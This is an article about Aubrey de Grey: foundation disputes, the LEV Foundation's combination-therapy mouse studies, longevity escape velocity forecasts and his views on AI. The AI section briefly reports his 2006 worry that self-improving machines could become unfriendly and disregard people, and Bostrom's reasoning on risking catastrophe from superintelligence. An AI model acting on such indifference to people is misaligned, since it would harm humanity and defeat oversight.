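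The board also offered de Grey a seat if he first carried out the recommendations of a professional he had engaged and that person then vouched for him. It invited Heart to join as well. De Grey refused, according to SENS Research Foundation's *A Message from the SRF Board of Directors*.

In April 2022 the legal press reported that a group of major donors to the 2021 fundraiser was suing the foundation for fraud. They alleged that when they donated in July 2021, the board was already planning to remove de Grey and hid this from them. They said they would not have donated had they known that he would not be directing how the foundation spent the money. The two sides settled before either had to hand over its documents, so no court ruled on the allegation. SENS Research Foundation's *Amicable Settlement of Donor Dispute* (2022), dated October 27, is one sentence long and gives no terms.

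In October 2024 the foundation merged with Lifespan.io to form the Lifespan Research Institute. The new charity kept the Mountain View laboratory and the news site, according to the institute's *lifespan.io and SENS Research Foundation Unite* (2024). On November 21 another donor, April Okita, sued it over similar accusations. No outcome appears to be public.

### The LEV Foundation and its target

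De Grey started the Longevity Escape Velocity (LEV) Foundation in 2022 and became its president and chief science officer. He has said the foundation resulted from the donors' settlement. Its main program tests whether several treatments together can do what none has done alone.

The program aims for robust mouse rejuvenation, which de Grey defines as adding at least 12 months to both the mean and the maximum lifespan of mice, with treatment beginning only at 18 months of age. The mice must come from a strain that normally lives at least 30 months on average, because scientists can easily lengthen the lives of sickly mice by correcting whatever makes them sickly. Treatment starts late so that a therapy that only slows the buildup of damage has less time to work.

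At 18 months old, an average mouse of such a strain has 12 months left to live, so success would double its remaining life. In a December 2025 newsletter, *Progress at LEVF* (2025), LEV Foundation described the target as doubling both mean and maximum remaining life. This newer definition is harder to meet for the longest-lived mice. If the top tenth of untreated mice reach 35 months, it requires 52 months, compared with 47 under the original definition.

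De Grey cares about the target mainly because of how he expects people to react to it. He argues in *The Mouse That Could Change Everything* that experts on aging avoid predicting when treatments will arrive because reviewers could hold it against them when they apply for grants. He expects a 12-month gain to make it safe for them to speak. They would then persuade popular broadcasters such as Joe Rogan and Oprah Winfrey, whose audiences would demand action, and politicians would fund a "COVID-scale war on aging". A mouse study can test only whether the 12-month gain is possible. The main support de Grey offers for the reactions he predicts is that he knows the scientists.

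### The first mouse study

The first study ran from early 2023 until the last mouse died on February 12, 2025. Ichor Life Sciences, a company in Syracuse, New York, housed 1,000 mice of a common laboratory strain. The researchers divided them into 10 groups of each sex, or about 50 mice per group, and began treatment at around 19 months. They tested four interventions:

- **Rapamycin**, mixed into the food.
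- **A senolytic**, made by attaching a sugar to the cancer drug navitoclax. Senescent cells contain a lot of an enzyme that removes the sugar, so the drug should become active mainly inside them.
- **Telomerase gene therapy**, which a virus delivered through the nose.
- **Blood-forming stem cells** from young donors. The researchers first gave the old mice drugs that drive their own stem cells out of the bone marrow.

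Some groups received a single treatment, one group received all four, and another received all except rapamycin. Of the two control groups, "naive" mice were left alone, while "mock" mice received sham injections and the liquids used to carry the drugs. Comparing the two shows how much the handling itself affected survival. The researchers also killed some animals for tissue samples when a certain share of their group had died, rather than at a certain age, so that they compared groups at a similar stage of decline.

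The mice given all four treatments outlived both sets of controls. More of them survived into late life, which raised their mean lifespan, but the study missed its target because the oldest did not live dramatically longer than usual.

| | Females | Males |
|---|---|---|
| Rapamycin alone | Nearly as good as all four treatments | Some benefit, but less than all four for most of the study |
| The other three without rapamycin | Matched the best groups for a year, then fell to the level of the controls | Repair treatments looked weak or even harmful when given alone |
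| All four | Better than controls, mostly because of rapamycin | The best evidence that the treatments help each other |

De Grey called this a "qualified win". In his May 31 update (LEV Foundation, 2025), he wrote that the study had definitely shown that repair treatments can have an additive effect when started in middle age, but that it had extended life only about as much as calorie restriction, and drugs that mimic it, had done for decades. Elsewhere he puts rapamycin's usual effect at three or four months. A gain of that size would be about a third of the way to the target.

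The evidence for an additive effect comes mainly from the males. In females, the three other treatments added little to rapamycin, and a group of 50 mice, less those killed for samples, is small enough for chance to move the curves somewhat. The male result is still worth following up because it is what one would expect if the treatments address different problems. But it also makes repair look more dependent on altered metabolism than de Grey originally allowed. He now suggests that rapamycin provides the "metabolic stability" mice need to tolerate and benefit from the other treatments.

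He blames the fading benefit in females on the dosing. The mice ate rapamycin with their food but received the repair treatments only once, so the damage could build up again. This explanation is plausible, and the difference in dosing made the comparison with rapamycin uneven. The benefit could also have faded if the treatments postponed one common cause of death for a while and left aging otherwise unchanged. Tissue samples might help distinguish these explanations. The foundation had stored them but lacked the money to analyze them. It estimated that analyzing the most useful subset would cost $50,000 to $100,000, and a full study about $300,000.

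The senolytic may hardly have been tested. The injected version had caused inflammation of the abdominal lining in pilot tests, so the researchers gave it by mouth. Given alone, it did not significantly lengthen the mice's lives. De Grey suspects that the sugar came off in the gut. He notes that the mice showed no loss of platelets, a known side effect of navitoclax, and infers that the drug was inactive or the dose too low. But navitoclax without the sugar also works when swallowed and would be expected to harm platelets, so too low a dose fits the evidence better. Either way, the study provides little evidence of what an effective senolytic would have added.

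### Adding telomerase and deleting it

De Grey proposed deleting telomerase, so it is odd that his study includes telomerase gene therapy. He does not appear to have explained this directly, but he could do so in two ways.

De Grey says the immediate aim of the mouse treatments is to prove that late-life rejuvenation is possible in a mammal. They are not meant as a prototype for people, and he chose treatments, including telomerase therapy, that had already lengthened the lives of mice. The virus used to deliver the telomerase gene mostly leaves it outside the chromosomes, so dividing cells gradually lose it. This brief boost carries less risk of cancer than permanently active telomerase. The plan to delete telomerase would also give people cells with long telomeres.

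### The second study

The planned second study is twice as large, with 2,000 mice in 20 treatment combinations, again with 50 of each sex in each group. Telomerase is not among its eight interventions, which LEV Foundation's *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation Study 2* describes as follows:

- stem cells of a type that gives rise to bone, fat and muscle, and that laboratories can grow in quantity
- a new senolytic, which interferes with how senescent cells handle fats
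- partial reprogramming, which briefly switches on genes that make old cells behave like younger ones
- fresh albumin, the main protein in blood plasma
- fats containing a heavy form of hydrogen, which resist free radical damage
- a drug that inhibits Cdc42, an enzyme that becomes overactive with age
- a treatment that blocks IL-11, a signaling protein that promotes inflammation and scarring
- the hormone oxytocin

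The researchers will repeat some of the repair treatments. All mice except those in the true control groups will also get rapamycin. The animals will have running wheels because the foundation doubts that any treatment can work fully in obese, inactive mice.

This design is better suited to reaching the target than to explaining the first study. Because every treated group gets rapamycin, the experiment can show what the other treatments add to the drug, but not whether repeated repair would keep working without it. Several of the eight treatments are also not repair in de Grey's original sense. The modified fats prevent damage, and the drugs against Cdc42 and IL-11 turn down overactive processes, which is what critics who blame aging on genetic programs would recommend. None of the eight directly targets mitochondrial mutations or the bonds that stiffen tissue, though SENS requires repairing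 those too. A failure would therefore not be strong evidence against SENS, and if the mice did live longer, it would be unclear whether repair alone was responsible.

De Grey estimates the cost at $5 million. The foundation had hoped to begin in the second half of 2025. It said it might start with only one sex if money ran short, even though the sexes had differed so much in the first study. A European consortium applied for a grant to cover part of the program, but its application scored 3.75 out of 5 for excellence, below the required 4. One evaluator thought the work lacked "radical novelty".

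In December 2025 the LEV Foundation reported that a pilot was under way and that the main phase would probably start around mid-2026, with significant results in 2028. Even on that schedule, the mice would have been only a few months into treatment in late 2026, too early to show whether the larger combination comes any closer to adding 12 months.

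## Longevity escape velocity, the Singularity and AI

Even a 12-month gain in mice would be far from the thousand-year human lives that de Grey talks about. He thinks the first treatments for people need not extend life nearly that much, because their users would live long enough to receive better ones. He uses the term "longevity escape velocity" for the rate of medical progress at which people's remaining healthy life stops shrinking as they grow older.

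### How escape velocity works

If a person has 20 years left to live and medicine adds r years to that remainder each year, the remainder shrinks by 1 − r years a year and the person lives another 20/(1 − r) years. At r = 0.2 that is 25 years, and at r = 0.5 it is 40. At r = 1 the remainder stays at 20 years however old the person gets, and above 1 it grows.

In *Escape Velocity* (2004), de Grey defined the threshold by death rates. At the ages when most people die, the risk of dying rises by about 10 percent with each year of age. If medicine cut the risk at every age by about 10 percent a year, the two changes would cancel out, and a 70-year-old with a 2 percent chance of dying in the next year would have the same chance at 71 and at 72. De Grey was reviewing a book on the economics of longer lives, and he complained that its contributors had not considered what would happen if death rates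 fell by more than 2 percent a year.

People at escape velocity can still die. If their risk of death stayed at 2 percent a year, half of those 70-year-olds would be dead within about 34 years. If it stayed at 0.1 percent, which is typical of a healthy young adult, half would still be alive after almost 700 years. Their survival therefore depends heavily on how frail they are when the treatments arrive. De Grey wrote that people who got the treatments only just in time would spend many years frail and at high risk, whereas slightly younger people would never become that frail. He estimated that if death rates kept falling by 10 percent a year, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only 5 to 10 years younger than the first to reach 150.

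He now usually explains the idea in terms of repair. In Doyle's *The Scientist Who Plans To End Aging Forever*, a podcast interview, he describes treatments that make a 60-year-old biologically 40. Twenty years later the patient is biologically 60 again and harder to treat, because more of the damage is of kinds the first treatments missed. By then, scientists have had 20 years to work out how to repair that damage.

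De Grey told Doyle that he coined "longevity escape velocity" about 28 years earlier, which would be the late 1990s. That is hard to reconcile with his statement in the same interview that he had the idea of repairing aging in 2000. Friend (2025), in *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It*, credits him with coining the phrase in 2004, but de Grey's paper from that year uses "actuarial escape velocity". He was using the current name by 2006. De Grey's contribution was to name the threshold and define it in numbers, but *An Interview With David Gobel* credits the concept to Gobel, his co-founder at the Methuselah Foundation, and the writer Robert Anton Wilson had made a similar argument in a 1978 essay.

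### The Methuselarity and the Singularity

The Methuselarity is the moment at which escape velocity is reached. De Grey wrote in an essay that he was naming it himself, but in a 2009 interview with the transhumanist publication *h+ Magazine*, he said that "someone recently gave it the rather neat name", according to Fight Aging!'s *Interview With Aubrey de Grey at h+ Magazine*. Someone else probably suggested the word and he put it into print, since he had no reason to credit another person with his own joke.

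The word "Methuselarity" is a play on the Singularity, a predicted point at which technological progress, usually through self-improving AI, becomes too fast to foresee. For de Grey, the main difference is that progress keeps accelerating in a Singularity, while the rate of progress needed to keep people from aging falls after the Methuselarity.

In a simple model, a body can hold 60 units of damage that nobody knows how to repair, and it gains one unit a year, so a person reaches the limit at age 60. Scientists then learn to repair half of this damage. That cuts the total to 30 units and the yearly gain to half a unit, so the person does not reach the limit again for another 60 years. A similar advance at that point halves both figures again and gives the person 120 more years, and the one after that gives 240, so scientists have longer to make each advance than they had for the last.

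The model assumes that scientists can always halve the remaining damage, and nobody knows whether they can. If one kind of fatal damage resists every treatment, the halving stops. De Grey defends the assumption by comparing it to the history of flight, in which inventors failed for centuries but improvement was fast and fairly steady after the Wright brothers succeeded. He concludes that refinements, unlike breakthroughs, are predictable. But a new treatment for 90-year-olds may take years to test, whereas aircraft designers could test a new wing in an afternoon.

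De Grey called escape velocity "far LESS speculative" than adding the first 30 years of healthy life. This can only be true of the step from the first treatments to the later ones, because escape velocity depends on the first treatments and so cannot be more likely than they are.

De Grey also claims that the Methuselarity would change the human condition more than the Singularity would. This is much easier to accept if AI stays in the background and people go on living much as before than if AI also brings about the end of aging or removes people's control over their future. Fight Aging!'s *Radical Life Extension and the Singularity* quotes the AI writer Michael Anissimov, who expected people to live for centuries but thought this had very little to do with the Singularity.

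In *The Unmasking of True Human Nature* (2009), an essay for Edge, de Grey predicted that even general technological progress would eventually slow. He argued that it depends on people wanting more, and that we have no flying cars because "we couldn't be bothered". Once technology had dealt with aging, disease and natural disasters, he expected people to lose interest in improving it further and enjoy what they had. Few other writers on the Singularity predict that it will end in contentment.

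### How far the date has moved

In 2004 de Grey wrote that effective human treatments were probably at least 25 years away and could take 100. He thought robust mouse rejuvenation was highly likely within ten years, given perhaps $100 million a year. In a talk at the 2006 Singularity Summit, transcribed as *Longevity Escape Velocity and the Singularity* (2007), he gave humans a 50 percent chance of reaching escape velocity within 25 or 30 years (by 2031 or 2036), "subject to good funding in the next ten years".

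In August 2026 de Grey told the podcaster Peter McCormack that the chance was 50 percent within 12 to 15 years, or 2038 to 2041. The middle of his range has moved from about 2033 to about 2039, a delay of six years over two decades. Because the forecast is slipping more slowly than time is passing, the date would arrive in about 2046 if the slippage continued at the same rate.

Other recent forecasts are similar. He told Doyle 12 to 15 years in a podcast that was online by January 2026, and he had not shortened the estimate by August. In *The Architect of Longevity*, an early 2026 interview with the Cypriot business outlet CBN, he put the chance at 50 percent or more by 2040. He conceded in the same interview that the best human lifespans are "hardly increasing at all at present". He prefers to measure how fast the component treatments are developing, because he expects little gain in lifespan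 until most of them are in place. That follows from his theory, but it also means that the lack of any gain so far cannot count against him.

The funding condition also makes his old forecasts hard to judge. The SENS Research Foundation's budget was a small fraction of the $100 million a year he had asked for, so nobody has tested his predictions for adequate funding. He still attaches the condition, and Extrapolate's *How We End Aging in 15 Years* gives his estimate as about 15 years "provided funding catches up". In 2018 he told Love, in *Aubrey de Grey is working to cure aging*, that money was the only thing he had got wrong. The modest results of the first mouse study have since also given him a scientific reason for caution.

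De Grey's mouse target has become easier since 2004. The 2004 paper called for tripling the remaining life of mice that had already lived two-thirds of a normal lifespan. In a strain that lives 30 months, mice treated at 20 months would have to live to 50. The current target is for the average mouse to live to 42 months. De Grey chose the 2004 figure as a conservative guess at what would end public disbelief, so he now expects a much smaller result to have the same effect.

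De Grey's current forecast, which he gave to Doyle, is that a convincing mouse result is likely within five years and that bringing human aging under control will take about ten more, once the public has demanded a war on aging. He answers the objection that a single drug takes about 15 years to develop by citing COVID. He said vaccine development had previously taken at least ten years, and that governments cut this to less than one by discarding their usual rules.

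The earlier record for developing a vaccine was about four years, for mumps. Public money and regulators' cooperation saved a great deal of time in 2020, but the Covid-19 vaccine trials were also short because so many volunteers caught the virus within months. Researchers testing whether a treatment keeps 60-year-olds healthy for longer have to wait for the untreated ones to fall ill.

### Advisers, donors and transhumanists

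De Grey gave his 2006 talk as an adviser to the host, the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of self-improving AI. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. De Grey said the institute wanted his experience of AI research and his advice on publicity. He also said that people who try to transform the human condition have much in common, whatever their field. The institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky later interviewed him for the website Bloggingheads. Yudkowsky wrote in *BHTV* that the interview was somewhat difficult because the two already agreed about most things.

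The same people are often involved in several of these organizations. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who interviewed de Grey for *h+ Magazine* in 2011, chaired the transhumanist association Humanity+ and advised the Singularity Institute, according to *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (2011). David Wood, who has been executive director of de Grey's LEV Foundation, was also a director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank with transhumanist roots, and an adviser to Goertzel's company SingularityNET. Wood and Chace had de Grey as a guest on their podcast in *Anticipating Longevity Escape Velocity*.

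In September 2006 the investor Peter Thiel, who also supported the Singularity Institute, pledged $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation, most of it to match other people's donations. De Grey has signed up for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Cryonics is a fallback for those who die before escape velocity is reached, and he told Extrapolate that the field is badly underfunded.

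Transhumanism is the movement that favors using technology to overcome human biological limits, including aging. De Grey shares this aim and has written for a transhumanist anthology, but he dislikes the word. In 2006 he objected to the idea of a "post-human" future whose inhabitants would look down on us as we look down on Neanderthals. He preferred the biologist Julian Huxley's definition from the 1950s, in which people go beyond their former limits but remain human.

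By 2018 his objection to "transhumanism" was mainly about persuasion. He told Love that it is a scary word for what is "just medicine". He also rejects "immortality", because it means having no risk of death from any cause, and people whose aging had been repaired could still be killed by a truck. Calling the work medicine is accurate for each treatment, but it leaves out much of what he predicts, including thousand-year lives and the end of pensions.

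### What he has said about AI

De Grey told Doyle that he first chose AI because he wanted machines to do the work that people do only for pay. He still expects automation to eliminate about half of all jobs. He sees this as an opportunity, since healthy old people would not need others to support them and retirement ages could fall. He calls a universal basic income a "very blunt instrument" for sharing the proceeds, and says that people who now get their self-esteem from a job will need another source of it.

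De Grey was more worried in his 2006 talk. He said that machines able to improve themselves might quickly become extraordinarily intelligent and decide that people did not matter. The Singularity Institute hoped to build Friendly AI first, a self-improving AI that would reliably keep valuing people. De Grey considered this worth trying but thought it might be impossible, because nobody knew how to let a machine change itself without also letting it become unfriendly.

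He was not sure that a Singularity would be good even if it went to plan, and said there might be such a thing as "too fast". He supported the institute mainly as a defense against AI that others might build carelessly, and rejected the common view among computer scientists that it was too early to worry.

One of his reasons was that he expected AI to advance without a great public effort, because inventing algorithms "goes on in people's heads" and needs only fairly cheap hardware. The hardware part no longer holds, because the leading models now depend on data centers that cost billions of dollars. But he was right that AI could advance without the kind of national program that put people on the moon.

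In 2009 de Grey told *h+ Magazine* that it is easy to write programs that rewrite a small part of themselves, but the rest of the program stays fixed. He suspected that a digital system able to change itself thoroughly enough to cause a Singularity might be mathematically impossible, according to Futurismic's *Aubrey de Grey on the Singularity*. Without one, he said, human intelligence would drastically limit the speed of progress. He offered no proof, and an AI might avoid the problem by designing a separate successor.

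De Grey was more confident in his Edge essay of the same year. He wrote that self-improving AI, machines that build with single atoms, and the defeat of aging were all likely, probably within a few decades, and that each would hasten the others. He also thought they were unlikely to wipe people out. One can expect some self-improvement and still doubt the extreme kind, but he did not mention that doubt in the essay.

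In 2011, Goertzel asked de Grey about a more limited AI, one about as intelligent as a great human scientist but able to hold all the world's biological data in memory. He wanted to know whether it could bring about the Methuselarity in five or ten years. De Grey thought this highly unlikely if the AI only analyzed existing knowledge, according to Fight Aging!'s *A Conversation with Aubrey de Grey on Aging and AI*. He thought it would have to do experiments to find out things nobody knew. He expected gene therapy, for example, to need a lot of trial and error. He still wanted people to build the AI, because he might be wrong and because even a small speedup would save many lives.

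Fight Aging! agreed that AI would not help much, but only because it expected little more than incremental advances in expert systems over the next two decades. AI has since progressed well beyond that forecast. De Grey's argument has held up better because it does not depend on AI being weak.

He held to this view in his 2026 interview with McCormack, where he explained why AI cannot replace the missing biological experiments. He also told Extrapolate that simulations, even of a single cell, can mislead without new physical data. He does see some uses for AI now. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Future of Aging* lists AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, among the advances he says are speeding up the field. In True Life Podcast's *Why We Will Defeat Aging in Our Lifetime*, he says AI can find patterns in the self-experiments of thousands of people. His foundation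 used little AI to build its database of rodent lifespan studies, but he expects AI to make a fuller one possible.

### What AI can shorten

AI can help before a mouse experiment by searching the literature, designing proteins and drugs, and suggesting which treatments to combine, and afterward by analyzing tissue samples. But it cannot make the mice age faster without changing what the experiment measures.

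Researchers can save time by buying mice that are already middle-aged. Half the untreated mice die over the next year, so the effect of a very good treatment should be visible by the end of it. But to meet de Grey's target, treated mice have to live an average of two years after treatment begins, and the longest-lived will survive longer than that.

Suppose a round of research takes one year to plan and two years to run. An AI that eliminated the planning would shorten the round only from three years to two. It could save much more time by choosing better treatments. If people would need four rounds to find a successful combination and the AI would need two, the search would take 4 years instead of 12. Laboratories can also test many combinations at once, if they have the money. De Grey's argument shows that AI can't skip the experiments, but it doesn't show that AI can save only a little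 time.

A reliable measure of biological age would help more, because researchers could then judge a treatment before the animals died. *Insilico's Co-CEO Has Big Hopes* (Negrin Ochoa, 2026) describes an attempt to measure it in patients who took rentosertib, a lung disease treatment from Insilico, a company that uses AI to develop drugs. Six "aging clocks", programs that estimate biological age from proteins, all gave these patients lower ages, by as much as six years.

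The company's co-chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, nevertheless expects to need a decade to prove that the drug works against aging, if regulators approve it at all. He called the idea that AI has brought us close to doubling lifespans "absolute nonsense", although he has a commercial incentive to be more optimistic. The clocks also need to be checked in long studies, because a drug can change the proteins they measure without making anyone live longer.

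Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularized the Singularity, expects AI to shorten the wait far more. Gefen (2026), in *'By 2032, we will defeat aging'*, reports Kurzweil's forecast that AI and molecular biology could bring escape velocity by 2032, and that scientists are far from convinced. In 2024 he gave 2029 as the date for people who are "diligent" about their health, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). In 2009 he claimed that by 2024 technology could return him to a biological age of 40. His date for escape velocity moved three years later between 2024 and 2026, a faster shift than de Grey's.

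De Grey told Love that he and Kurzweil want the same thing, but that Kurzweil lacks the biology to judge the specifics. He also objects to Kurzweil's curves on mathematical grounds. Each technology speeds up and then levels off, and progress resumes only when someone finds a replacement. If a technology doubles in power every two years for a decade, and its successor then takes five years to arrive, the long-term doubling time is three years, so a forecast based only on the good decade will be too optimistic. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, shares Kurzweil's optimism. In November 2026 he predicted major medical advances from AI within 18 months and said AI could make death a choice, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026).

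The philosopher Nick Bostrom draws a more radical conclusion from the deaths that aging causes. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He argues that even a high risk of catastrophe can be worth taking if only people already alive are considered. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

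The case for hurrying AI weakens as damage repair looks more promising. As a rough illustration, suppose a person has 40 years left and a safe superintelligence would extend that to 1,000. If nothing else can defeat aging, the gamble on superintelligence raises the person's expected lifespan as long as the risk of death is below 96 percent. But suppose de Grey is right that there is an even chance of reaching escape velocity without superintelligence, and that this would also give 1,000 years. Waiting would then give an average of 520 years, and the acceptable risk would fall to 48 percent.

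In his 2011 reply to Goertzel, de Grey considered only the benefit of AI. He says that aging kills about 110,000 people a day, so defeating it a year sooner would save some 40 million lives. That is a strong reason to want AI's help, but in 2006 he had described how the same technology might kill everyone.
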